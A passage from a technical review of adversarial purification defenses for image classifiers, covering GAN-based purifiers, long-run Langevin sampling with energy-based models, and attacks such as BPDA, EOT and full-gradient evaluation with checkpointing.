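| Search in the range with averaged noise | 200 steps, 10 starts | up to 4.0 | 5% |

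The defense's random errors had made adversarial examples harder to find, but they existed for at least 95% of images. Six tries per image give an attacker more chances to succeed by luck against a randomized defense, though that can hardly explain a fall in accuracy to 5%. The test is weaker evidence about small perturbations. A change of length 4.0 is large for a digit, and the table has no result for the actual defense at 1.5, the length Jalal and colleagues used to train their own classifiers.

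The 20,000-step version also seems impractical, since it would take more than a minute per digit at the speed Samangouei and colleagues measured.

### Pairs of latent codes and adversarial training

Jalal and colleagues adapted their attack on Defense-GAN from a more general attack on a generic defense they called Invert and Classify. This defense projects the input onto a generator's range by gradient descent, rejects the input if the projection is more than $\eta$ away from it, and otherwise classifies the projection. This is Defense-GAN with its detector.

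To fool it, an attacker needs a real image $x$ and a changed image $x'$ at most $\varepsilon$ apart, which the defense projects to $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ and classifies differently. Neither projection moved its image by more than $\eta$, so by the triangle inequality the two projections are at most $2\eta+\varepsilon$ apart. Jalal and colleagues searched directly for such pairs, and called this the overpowered attack:

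$$\sup_{z,z'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2^2 \le (2\eta+\varepsilon)^2$$

The attacker chooses both images and can effectively decide where the projection lands. The largest loss found by a perfect search is therefore an upper bound on the damage from any real attack, even when the defender's gradient descent stops in the wrong place. A large loss does not guarantee an equally damaging real attack, because the pair may be far from any real photograph. For this reason, breaking Defense-GAN itself required a version of the search tied to test images.

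They tried the pair attack on a CelebA classifier that distinguishes men from women. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs were within the attack's distance limit, and the classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of those. The differences between the images were often small but meaningful, such as facial hair or wider eyes. The paper lists 0% accuracy for the projection defense under this attack, but it also reports that none of the pairs changed the final label when the actual search ran. The 0% seems to describe an ideal projection. Athalye and colleagues had found the same gap between ideal and actual projection on MNIST.

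The proposed remedy was to train the classifier on these pairs, so that it learns to give similar answers to nearby images in the generator's range. The training objective mixes the worst pair with the ordinary loss on the $N$ training images:

$$\inf_\theta \; \mu \sup_{z,z'} \mathcal{L}\big(C_\theta(G(z)),C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(y^{(i)},C_\theta(x^{(i)})\big)$$

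The pairs must again lie close together, here within $2\eta+2\varepsilon$ of each other. The search for pairs covers a few latent variables instead of all pixels, and it can find hard cases that are not near any training image. However, if real images lie far from the generator's range, $\eta$ has to be large, and the classifier trains against an unrealistically strong attacker.

On MNIST, Jalal and colleagues started from a network adversarially trained with PGD at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5. They took one small gradient step on 50 pairs, continued ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data, and repeated this cycle about ten times. The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can also generate new images. TRADES is a 2019 variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances natural and robust accuracy.

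| Attack on the MNIST test set | PGD training | TRADES | With latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, $\ell_2$ budget 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps, $\ell_2$ budget 2.5 | 75.9% | 68.9% | 95.2% |

These networks classify the input image directly, without projecting it at test time. Jalal and colleagues observed that ordinary adversarial training could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images while staying near 90% on test images, and they suggested that the pairs supply new hard cases. If so, the gain would come from better generalization.

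There is reason to be cautious about the result in the second row of the table. Raising the budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered the accuracy of the other two networks by 14 and 23 points but lowered this one's by only about one point. A robust network should lose more than that when the budget grows by two thirds, and accuracy that barely changes with the budget is one sign that a gradient attack is failing. The reported attacks are all PGD with 40 or 100 steps, and a test with SPSA or another gradient-free attack would help show whether they failed here.

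On CelebA, the training was combined with the projection. Natural accuracy was 97% without a defense, 84% with the projection alone and 90% with both. Under the pair attack, accuracy was 0% with the projection alone and 90% after training. The trained classifier still gave different answers for the two images in 22% of the pairs when a new pair attack was run against it. Training with too many generated pairs could also make the MNIST classifier overfit to the generator's artifacts and guess at random on real digits.

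### Adversarial examples on the manifold as generalization errors

An image that defeats a perfect projector may have changed class. A generator that can draw every digit can turn a 4 into a 9 through small changes to its code, and a classifier that then labels the image 9 is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image whose original label is still the most probable one under the real data distribution, but which the classifier labels differently. They enforced this by training a separate generator for each class, so that changing the code of a 4 yields only other images of a 4.

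They also tested what protects against such images. They trained five classifiers at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked all of them both on the manifold and in the usual way. With more data, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, but the success rate of the usual attack hardly changed. More data therefore reduced the errors that purification cannot fix, but gave little protection against the off-manifold attacks that purification is meant to stop.

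Training on on-manifold adversarial images also reduced test error, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was largest on the synthetic letters, where the researchers knew the exact manifold. It was smaller on handwritten characters, where they had to learn the manifold, and smallest on clothing. Training on images with small shifts, rotations and similar distortions, chosen to raise the classifier's loss, restored the benefit on the characters and clothing without needing a generator. Random distortions of the same kind worked less well.

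A defense might combine a purifier that removes off-manifold changes with a classifier trained against on-manifold ones. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested on-manifold training without a purifier. The experiment replaced photographs from a subset of ImageNet with their projections onto the range of StyleGAN, a high-quality image generator, so that every image lay exactly on a known manifold. Training on adversarial images from that manifold improved natural accuracy and robustness to on-manifold attacks, but ordinary norm-bounded attacks still broke the classifier. Training on both on-manifold and norm-bounded adversarial images gave about the same robustness to norm-bounded attacks as standard adversarial training, with better natural accuracy.

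Results also depend on the generator. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) found that training on adversarial images from an earlier latent-space search, which used a weaker, class-conditional GAN, reduced accuracy on clean images. It also notes that an earlier method that trained on StyleGAN-generated images had to compute a latent code for every training image in advance, which takes too much computation for large datasets.

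### Later purifiers that invert a generator

Finding the code that produces a given image is called GAN inversion, and later purifiers are mostly attempts to do it faster or better. Lin and colleagues, who include two of the Defense-GAN researchers, trained an encoder network $I$ that predicts the code directly. Their method, InvGAN, starts the search from $I(x)$ and needs no random restarts.

The encoder is trained without real images. At each step, a random code $z$ is drawn, and the encoder learns to recover it from the generated image $G(z)$. The loss combines the error in the recovered code, the pixel error in the image regenerated from that code, and a discriminator's penalty for regenerated images that look unlike the generator's usual output. The loss ignores pixel error below a set size, because forcing it to zero gives blurry images.

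On CIFAR-10, a direct 200-step search matched the input more closely than the encoder's guess alone, with a mean squared error of 0.03 against 0.10. Yet a classifier recognized only 44% of the images from the search, compared with 59% of the encoder's. The code that best matches the pixels can produce the wrong object, so the reconstruction error that Defense-GAN minimizes may be a poor guide to whether a classifier will recognize the image.

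Lin and colleagues then retested both purifiers, with a larger generator on CIFAR-10. The one-step and Carlini-Wagner attacks in the table targeted only the classifier. The other two attacks accounted for the purifier, one by taking gradients through the encoder and generator and the other by using BPDA. The attacks do not all have the same budget, so the results are comparable only between the two purifiers within a column.

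| Dataset and purifier | Natural | One-step | Carlini-Wagner | Through generator | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Defense-GAN | 98% | 83% | 96% | 92% | 79% |
| MNIST, InvGAN | 99% | 78% | 99% | 92% | 87% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN | 81% | 34% | 80% | 54% | 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST, InvGAN | 88% | 28% | 87% | 49% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN | 44% | 43% | 44% | 44% | no result |
| CIFAR-10, InvGAN | 66% | 60% | 58% | 61% | no result |

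InvGAN was more accurate on clean images from every dataset and lost less accuracy under BPDA on the two simpler ones. On CIFAR-10, BPDA produced such heavy noise that Lin and colleagues did not report the accuracy, and they took this to mean that small perturbations cannot easily fool InvGAN. But a weak attack could produce the same result. BPDA with the identity function assumes that the purifier returns something close to its input, which is clearly untrue of a purifier that lowers the classifier's accuracy by almost a third.

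The attack through the generator was weak as well. It lowered the accuracy of the undefended CelebA classifier only from 97% to 96%. Unlike the attacks that broke Defense-GAN, it perturbed the input image instead of searching among latent codes, and it did not average over the purifier's errors. InvGAN's results therefore don't show whether it would withstand the attack that reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%.

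On MNIST, attacks on the classifier alone mostly changed the empty background around the digit. BPDA had to erase parts of the strokes to fool the whole defense, much as the on-manifold attack of Stutz and colleagues removed the tail of an 8.

Better generators extended the method to larger images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used StyleGAN2 purifiers as baselines for high-resolution portraits. One version searched for the latent code by gradient descent, one used an encoder, and one combined the two. The search minimized a perceptual distance, which compares images by the features a network extracts, and the result hardly changed after about 500 steps.

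*Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) replaced the GAN with a consistency model, a network that turns random noise into an image in very few steps. Its purifier, CMAP, draws several random latent vectors and adjusts them by gradient descent until their images match the input in pixel values and local structure. According to the paper, gradient-based white-box attacks will struggle because the attacker's changes cannot directly influence the search over latent vectors.

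Samangouei and colleagues had relied on similar reasoning six years earlier. The search compares each candidate with the attacked image, so any change to that image changes the search's target. Jalal and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need to differentiate through the search if the generator can produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

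## Long-run Langevin sampling with an energy-based model

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN replace the input with a single best image, either the most probable one nearby or the closest one a generator can produce. A purifier can instead draw a random sample, starting from the input and taking many small, partly random steps through images that are probable under a generative model, until little of the attacker's change remains. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, did this with an energy-based model and 1,500 steps per image. They reported 54.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a classifier trained only on ordinary images, about nine percentage points more than Mądry and colleagues had reached with adversarial training.

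### Energy, sampling and training

An energy-based model (EBM) is a network with weights $\theta$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a single number, the energy $U(x;\theta)$. Lower energy means a more probable image:

$$p(x;\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\exp\{-U(x;\theta)\}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \int \exp\{-U(x;\theta)\}\,dx$$

The constant $Z$ is a sum over every possible image, so nobody can compute it, but most uses of the model don't need it. If the energies of two images differ by 3, the image with the lower energy is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable, whatever $Z$ is. The constant also drops out of the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the image, which is $-\nabla_x U$. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) points out that this makes gradient-based sampling methods practical.

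Langevin dynamics is one such method. Each step moves the image down the energy gradient and adds fresh Gaussian noise:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \tau\,\xi_k - \tfrac12\tau^2\,\nabla_x U(x_k;\theta), \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\tau$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is the noise. After enough small steps, the images follow the distribution $p$ wherever the chain began. A strictly correct sampler would also reject some steps, but most researchers omit the rejections when $\tau$ is small.

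Training needs the same sampler. The goal is to make the training images as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log p = U + \log Z$. The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to the weights equals minus the average derivative of the energy over the model's own samples. This gives a gradient that a trainer can estimate from $n$ training images $x_i^+$ and $m$ samples $x_i^-$ from the model:

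$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta U(x_i^+;\theta) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \nabla_\theta U(x_i^-;\theta)$$

Each training update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that the model currently generates, called negative samples. Generating negative samples requires running Langevin chains at every update, which makes training slow. Researchers usually reduce this work by starting new chains from the negative samples of earlier updates. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, kept a buffer of past samples and started 95% of the chains from it and the rest from random noise.

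Raising the energy of unrealistic samples may also make the likelihoods more trustworthy than those of the PixelCNN and Glow models, which assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images they were trained on. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) measured how well models of CIFAR-10 separate its test images from house numbers by likelihood. Glow had an AUROC of 0.05, Du and Mordatch's model 0.63, and the paper's own EBM 0.67. The two EBMs do better than chance but are far from reliable.

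### Early defenses with short chains

Du and Mordatch trained an EBM, now usually called IGEBM, with a separate energy for each class, and labeled an image by the class with the lowest energy. The model's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 49.6%. Before classifying, they ran ten Langevin steps from the input under each class's energy and kept the result within 0.03 of the input. Under PGD attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget above 13/255, they found the model more robust than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Their attack computed its gradients without the sampling because PGD had been less successful when it included the sampling, which is a sign that the gradients through the sampling were poor.

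Grathwohl and colleagues obtained an EBM from an ordinary classifier. If $f(x)[y]$ is the logit for class $y$, they define the energy as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y \exp\big(f(x)[y]\big)$$

Adding the same number to all logits changes the energy but not the class probabilities. For example, two images with logits of (5, 1) and (9, 5) have the same class probabilities, but the second has an energy lower by 4 and is therefore about 55 times as probable under the model. JEM is a single network trained both to classify images and to model their distribution. It reached 92.9% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier.

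Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM with zero, one and ten Langevin steps before classification. The attacker took gradients through the sampling steps and averaged over five runs. JEM was much more robust than an ordinary classifier and became more robust with more steps, but it was still less robust than adversarial training at many perturbation budgets. Gradient-free attacks did worse than PGD, which they took as evidence that the gradients through the sampler had not vanished. They expected longer chains to help more but did not have enough compute to attack them, and for the same reason they attacked only 300 images.

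Hill and colleagues later retested both models with a simpler attack, PGD on the classifier alone, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Each table cell gives natural accuracy, then accuracy under this attack, in percent.

| Model | No sampling | 10 steps | 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGEBM | 47.1 / 32.2 | 48.9 / 36.7 | 48.7 / 37.5 |
| JEM | 92.8 / 9.3 | 90.9 / 12.6 | 75.5 / 23.8 |
| Hill and colleagues | 95.3 / 0.0 | 95.9 / 0.01 | 84.1 / 78.9 |

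JEM kept only 12.6% accuracy with ten steps. Hill and colleagues reported that this attack, which ignores the purifier, was at least as strong as the original papers' attacks through the sampler, and sometimes much stronger. They suspected that differentiating through the Langevin steps had obfuscated the gradients, since each step contains a gradient that the attacker must differentiate again.

A third defense, MALADE, used Langevin steps without an EBM. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues, 2018) estimated the gradient of $\log p$ with a denoising autoencoder, whose correction to a noisy image points towards more probable images. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that plain sampling can drift into a neighboring class. In one example, an attacker had changed a 6 so that the classifier labeled it an 8, and sampling removed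 the attack but turned the digit into a 5. MALADE therefore trains the autoencoder with class information, so that the steps lead back towards the original class.

Srinivasan and colleagues argued that MALADE would resist white-box attacks because its output can land anywhere in the right class, so an attacker can't steer it to a particular weak spot. But in the comparison by Hill and colleagues, MALADE's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.5% under PGD at 8/255, so random dispersion was not enough by itself.

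### Why long chains went wrong

With most EBMs, running the chain for longer ruins the image. Du and Mordatch noticed that many steps gave oversaturated images. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, found the same defect in every earlier model they examined. Samples looked realistic after about as many steps as were used in training, but later samples had much lower energy than any real photograph and looked nothing like one.

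They traced this to the way the network adapts to a short chain. If training starts each chain from random noise and stops it after 100 steps, the network can produce good negatives by making its gradient just strong enough to turn noise into a realistic image in 100 steps. With 200 steps, it learns to move the image half as far per step. In both cases the average energies of real and generated images balance, so training appears to work. But training hasn't made the energy level out around real images, so a chain that continues past step 100 keeps moving to lower energy.

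Chains that start from earlier samples fail in another way when the noise is weak. Sampling then amounts to gradient descent and too easily finds images with lower energy than the training images. As a result, the training updates flatten the energy until it is nearly constant.

The remedy is to add enough noise that the network has to learn a gradient that balances it, because otherwise the noise would destroy the samples during training. For small images with pixel values between −1 and 1, Nijkamp and colleagues found that a step size near 0.015 worked. With 500 Langevin steps per update and chains that continued from earlier updates, they trained EBMs whose long-run samples still looked like photographs. Chains that started from noise needed about 20,000 steps. Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's update, seemed to prevent realistic long-run samples, while plain stochastic gradient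 descent (SGD) with a low learning rate allowed them. Nijkamp and colleagues did not explain this empirical finding.

Hill and colleagues ran into the same problem with Adam but wanted to keep its speed, so they trained with Adam first and then with SGD. After 50,000 batches with Adam, the network produced realistic samples in 100 steps, but its long-run samples were still very unrealistic. Over the remaining 100,000 batches with SGD, the short-run samples hardly changed, while the long-run samples gradually came to resemble them. This took about a fifth of the computation that Nijkamp and colleagues had needed and made the method work on CIFAR-10. The network has fewer than 700,000 weights, and sampling from it is 20 to 30 times faster than from IGEBM or JEM.

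### Forgetting the perturbation but keeping the class

A toy example with a single pixel shows what the extra steps do. The energy, $U(x) = (x-0.5)^2/(2\cdot 0.1^2)$, has a single minimum at 0.5, and normal values lie within about 0.1 of it. With a step size of 0.01, each Langevin step moves the value 0.5% of the way towards the minimum and adds noise. If one chain starts from the original value and another from a value that an attacker has raised by 0.031, and both use the same noise, the gap between them shrinks by 0.5% per step. After 100 steps the gap is still 0.019, or 61% of its original size, but after 1,500 steps it is almost zero. Ten steps, as in the early defenses, would remove about 5% of the perturbation.

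Now suppose the energy has two valleys, one for cats and one for dogs, separated by a ridge 10 units higher than the valley floors. An image on the ridge is about 22,000 times less probable than one on the floor, so a chain that starts among the cats will probably stay there for a long time. An infinitely long chain would visit both valleys, and its distribution would no longer depend on where it started. The defense therefore needs a chain long enough to mix within a valley but too short to cross the ridge. Physicists call a long-lasting but impermanent state metastable, and Hill and colleagues rely on metastability to preserve the image's class.

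Their defense therefore assumes that the valleys of the EBM match the classes of a separately trained classifier. They found that this match occurred without special training. It is imperfect, since the 1,500 steps reduced natural accuracy from 95.3% to 84.1%. Attacks can also still succeed. If a perturbation pushes a cat image over the ridge, the sampler will settle in the dog valley and reinforce the wrong label. A smaller perturbation that moves the image closer to the ridge still raises the chance that sampling will cross it.

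Hill and colleagues also found that adversarial images tended to have higher energy than natural ones, as the manifold hypothesis predicts, but only slightly.

Langevin sampling avoids one weakness of PixelDefend because its noise keeps the chain away from the flat or cartoon-like images that have the highest likelihood. Hill and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying the noise by a factor $\eta$. Weaker noise gave oversaturated images, stronger noise gave noisy ones, and only values of $\eta$ close to the training value of 1 gave realistic ones.

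### The argument from chaos

Hill and colleagues gave a second reason to expect robustness. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting point grow exponentially, and the maximal Lyapunov exponent measures the rate:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty} \frac1t \log\frac{|\delta X(t)|}{|\delta X(0)|}$$

Here $\delta X(t)$ is the gap at time $t$ between two chains that began an infinitesimal distance apart, and a positive $\lambda$ means the dynamics are chaotic. For the trained EBM, the estimated $\lambda$ was zero with weak noise and turned positive just below a noise strength of $\eta = 1$. The defense runs at $\eta = 1$, so it operates slightly inside the chaotic region.

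Chains with the same noise move closer together in the single valley of the toy example, but in the real energy they move apart until two nearly identical inputs yield images that differ as much as two separate samples from the same valley. The chain still forgets its input in a sense, because the final image contains little information about the exact starting point. Hill and colleagues concluded that BPDA cannot get informative gradients through such a transformation. A small change to the attack changes the purified image unpredictably, so the attacker can't tell which changes raised the loss.

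But this argument is about how hard adversarial examples are to find, not whether they exist. A chaotic purifier has what Athalye and colleagues call exploding gradients. It may also protect less than it seems to, because the defender averages over many runs. The average can change smoothly with the input even when each run is chaotic, and an attacker who can estimate how it changes can use that estimate to guide the attack.

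### Averaging predictions over many runs

The output of the sampler differs from run to run, so the label can differ too. Hill and colleagues therefore defined the defended classifier as the average of its logits over all possible runs, and approximated that average with $H$ parallel runs:

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T(x)}\big[f(T(x))\big] \;\approx\; \hat F_H(x) = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^H f(\hat x_h), \qquad \hat x_h \sim T(x)$$

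The defender now averages over the purifier's randomness, so an EOT attacker targets the same average that the defender uses.

Earlier evaluations often judged a randomized defense by a single run, or by the 10 to 30 runs that the attacker used, which can count a chance error as a successful attack. Suppose the purifier leads to a wrong label in 5% of runs on an unmodified image. An evaluator who checks one run after each of 50 attack steps has a 92% chance of seeing at least one error, even if the attack never changes the image. Hill and colleagues found many images whose labels varied when they averaged about 10 runs but were consistently correct when they averaged about 150.

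They used 150 runs for the defense. The attacker used 15, because computing gradients with 150 at every step would have been extremely expensive. Their attack, which combines BPDA with EOT, works as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the perturbation budget.
2. Purify the image in 15 parallel runs and average the classifier's logits.
3. If the averaged label is wrong, check it with 150 new runs. The attack succeeds only if the label is still wrong.
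4. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 15 purified images, average these gradients, and move the input by 2/255 along their sign, staying inside the budget.
5. Repeat for up to 50 steps, and use five random starts in all.

The 150-run check makes the result fairer, but the result then applies to a defense that takes more computation. An image that gets the wrong label in 40% of single runs may always get the right one from the average, but a user who runs the purifier only once would still face the 40% error rate on that image.

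### How many steps the defense needs

To choose the chain length, Hill and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images with purifiers of different lengths, using only seven runs per attack step to save time. Chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness. Robust accuracy rose gradually with longer chains and levelled off at around 2,000 steps. Longer chains also reduced natural accuracy and took more computing time, so Hill and colleagues chose 1,500 steps.

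They repeated the test with an EBM of the same design trained with Adam throughout. Its long-run samples became oversaturated, and the classifier could no longer recognize them. Neither natural nor robust accuracy was high at any useful chain length. This supports their explanation of why JEM and IGEBM did poorly. JEM's accuracy on unmodified images fell by 17 points over 1,500 steps, and IGEBM avoided saturation only by keeping the image within 0.03 of the input, which also preserved part of the perturbation. Grathwohl and colleagues had seen a related effect during training, when their young chains almost always showed frogs and their old ones cars, a drift between classes that would make a sampler a poor purifier.

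### Results on CIFAR-10 and other datasets

The table shows the accuracies, in percent, that Hill and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They evaluated their own defense on the whole test set. ME-Net masks some pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest, and trains its classifier on such reconstructions.

| Defense | Classifier trained on | Attack | Natural | Robust |
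|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run EBM | ordinary images | BPDA with EOT | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| Standard adversarial training | adversarial images | PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | adversarial images | PGD | 84.9 | 56.4 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | adversarial images | PGD | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| PixelDefend | ordinary images | BPDA | 95 | 9 |
| ME-Net | transformed images | BPDA with EOT | 94 | 15 |

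The attack on the classifier alone had left the EBM defense at 78.9% accuracy, and accounting for the purifier lowered its accuracy by another 24 points. The defense still beat standard adversarial training and came close to TRADES, which no earlier purifier had done with an unmodified classifier. Hill and colleagues contrasted it with purifiers like ME-Net, whose transformations damage images so much that the classifier must be trained on the transformed images. They compared such training to adversarial training, with the defender's transformation in place of the attack.

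However, the attacks in the table are not equally strong. PGD on an adversarially trained network uses that network's exact gradients, whereas the attack on the EBM uses approximate gradients with an unknown error. The nine-point lead over standard adversarial training is valid only if both attacks come equally close to the worst case.

On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the defense had 92.2% natural accuracy and 67.6% robust accuracy at the same budget. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, was harder, and natural accuracy was only 51.7%. Hill and colleagues suggested that sampling should preserve images more faithfully when classification depends on fine details.

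Hill and colleagues also varied the attack budget and norm on CIFAR-10. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the EBM defense was more robust than standard adversarial training at medium budgets, but less robust than adversarial training with extra unlabeled images. Under medium and large $\ell_2$ attacks, it was much more robust than standard adversarial training and also beat the version with unlabeled images. Hill and colleagues named as a likely reason that both competitors had trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, while the EBM had trained against none. The $\ell_2$ results therefore reflect the competitors' limited generalization to other attacks as much as the purifier's strength.

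### Cost

One purification run on a batch of 100 images took about 13 seconds on a single RTX 2070 Super, a consumer graphics card. Averaging 150 runs for a single image therefore takes about 20 seconds, compared with about 0.7 seconds for Defense-GAN and 0.3 for PixelDefend. Hill and colleagues noted that 50 steps of PGD on their large classifier take about as long as one 1,500-step chain, so a defender who runs one chain per image, rather than 150, can purify images about as fast as an attacker who ignores the purifier can produce them.

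One evaluation of the 10,000 test images took about 2.5 days on four of these cards. With 50 attack steps and 15 runs per step, the images need 7.5 million purifications, which would take 2.8 days at the measured speed. The 2.5 days therefore probably cover one of the five random starts, with some time saved because the attack stops on images it has already broken. Few independent researchers have enough compute to try several new attacks at this scale. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) described chains of more than 1,000 steps as computationally demanding even on modern hardware, and used score networks instead, which estimate the gradient of $\log p$ directly.

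### No gradient through the sampler

Hill and colleagues tested whether more computation would strengthen their attack by running it on 1,000 images for up to 1,000 steps, with 20 runs per step. Most successes came within the first 50 steps and a few more within several hundred. They attributed some of these later successes to remaining randomness in the 150-run check. More runs per step helped the attacker up to 20 or 30, so the attack in the main test, which used 15, was slightly weaker than it could have been, though its five random starts probably narrowed the difference.

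All these checks still used BPDA with the identity function. That substitute suited PixelDefend, which could change each value by at most 16/255, but the long-run sampler has no such limit. By design, its output should lose the details of the input, and the 11-point loss in natural accuracy shows that it often changes an image enough to mislead the classifier. The identity is therefore a much cruder substitute here, and more steps or more runs can't correct a direction that is wrong on average.

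An attacker could also have differentiated through all 1,500 steps. This needs second derivatives of the energy network at every step and, with ordinary backpropagation, a lot of memory. Hill and colleagues did not try it. They regarded BPDA with EOT as the strongest known attack on purifiers, and attacks through the sampler on JEM and IGEBM had done no better than PGD on the classifier alone. They also did not test a gradient-free search like SPSA, which had revealed PixelDefend's weakness two years earlier.

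The 54.9% was thus an upper bound on robust accuracy from one family of attacks. The chaos argument implies that these attacks would struggle even if adversarial examples were common. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* later reported that attacks using exact gradients through the whole chain reduced an EBM defense of this kind to about 6% robust accuracy.

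## The Langevin defense attacked with exact gradients

The long-run Langevin defense had not been tested with exact gradients until May 2026, when Yuan Du, Mitchel Hill and HanQin Cai published an attack called MEFA. Hill had also helped design the defense. MEFA computes the gradient exactly through all 1,500 sampling steps, while the older attack treated the sampler as the identity function. On 510 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports 6.1% robust accuracy for an EBM defense that kept about 50% under the older attack. But this EBM was a retrained variant with a smoother energy network. For the original network, the paper gives results only for the older attack, which left 53.5% robust accuracy.

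### Earlier evidence against the identity approximation

By 2022 it was already clear that BPDA with the identity function can make a purifier look much stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on every input. Seven of them purify the image, but only one uses a generative model to do so. The table gives the robust accuracy of these seven in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the last column compares their running time with that of the classifier alone. A discriminator here is a network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones.

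| What the purifier optimizes | Reported | Retested | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss summed over all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Confidence in the classifier's own label | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Agreement between altered copies of the image | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Discriminator score, one step | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Discriminator score, ten steps | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
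| Similar features across altered copies | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Image probability under an EBM | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

In the four rows where the classifier alone kept more than 40% accuracy, purification lowered accuracy in three and did not improve it in the fourth.

The EBM in the last row comes from *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*. The purifier adds Gaussian noise to the image, takes ten steps towards higher probability without further noise, and averages the predictions from ten such runs. Its original evaluation used BPDA with the identity. Croce and colleagues pointed out that BPDA was unnecessary because every part of the purifier is differentiable. They computed gradients directly, averaged them over 200 noise draws, and needed only ten attack steps to reduce accuracy to 33.7%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based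 Adversarial Purification*, found nearly the same gap, with 66.9% accuracy under BPDA and 33.5% under direct gradients.

Croce and colleagues attacked the purifier in the third row with an improved version of BPDA. They averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images instead of using only the last one, and 1,000 attack steps reduced accuracy to 3.7%. They warned that the identity becomes a weaker substitute as the number of iterations grows, and that direct gradients through a long procedure may vanish or explode. They listed the long-run Langevin defense in an index of related work but did not attack it.

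### Why the identity misleads over a long run

The derivative of one Langevin step with respect to its starting image is

$$\frac{\partial x_{k+1}}{\partial x_k} = I - \tfrac12\tau^2\,\nabla_x^2 U(x_k;\theta)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\tau$ is the step size and $\nabla_x^2 U$ contains the second derivatives of the energy, which describe how it curves. The derivative of the whole run is the product of 1,500 such matrices. BPDA with the identity drops the curvature term from each one. The error at a single step is tiny, but the errors compound.

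In the earlier example of a single pixel in a single energy valley, only about 0.05% of the difference between two inputs remains after 1,500 steps, whereas the identity approximation treats all of it as remaining. On a ridge between two valleys, the energy curves the other way and each step widens the difference. If the curvature is equally strong, 300 steps near the ridge multiply the difference by about 4.5. An attacker who relies on the identity therefore uses much of the perturbation budget on changes that the sampler will erase, and gives no extra weight to changes that could push the image into another valley.

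### Gradient checkpointing

Computing the exact product seemed impractical because ordinary backpropagation needs so much memory, especially since each Langevin step already contains a forward and a backward pass through the energy network. Hill and colleagues had given computational infeasibility as a reason for using BPDA, and Lee and Kim write that most designers of such purifiers treated BPDA as the strongest available attack because of memory limits. Du, Hill and Cai measured memory use for one CIFAR-10 image. It rose in proportion to the number of steps, and after 150 steps, a tenth of the full run, the attack no longer fitted on a 16 GB graphics card.

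Gradient checkpointing, which Tianqi Chen and colleagues described in 2016 for training deep networks, saves memory by computing each step twice:

1. Run the sampler forwards without recording the computation. Save only the image $x_k$ and the noise $\xi_k$ at each step.
2. Classify the final image $x_K$ and compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to it.
3. Load the last saved image and its noise, repeat that single step with recording switched on, and carry the gradient back across it.
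4. Discard the recording and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the input.

Each pass through the third stage applies the chain rule once:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{k+1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{k+1}}{\partial x_k}, \qquad k = K-1,\dots,0$$

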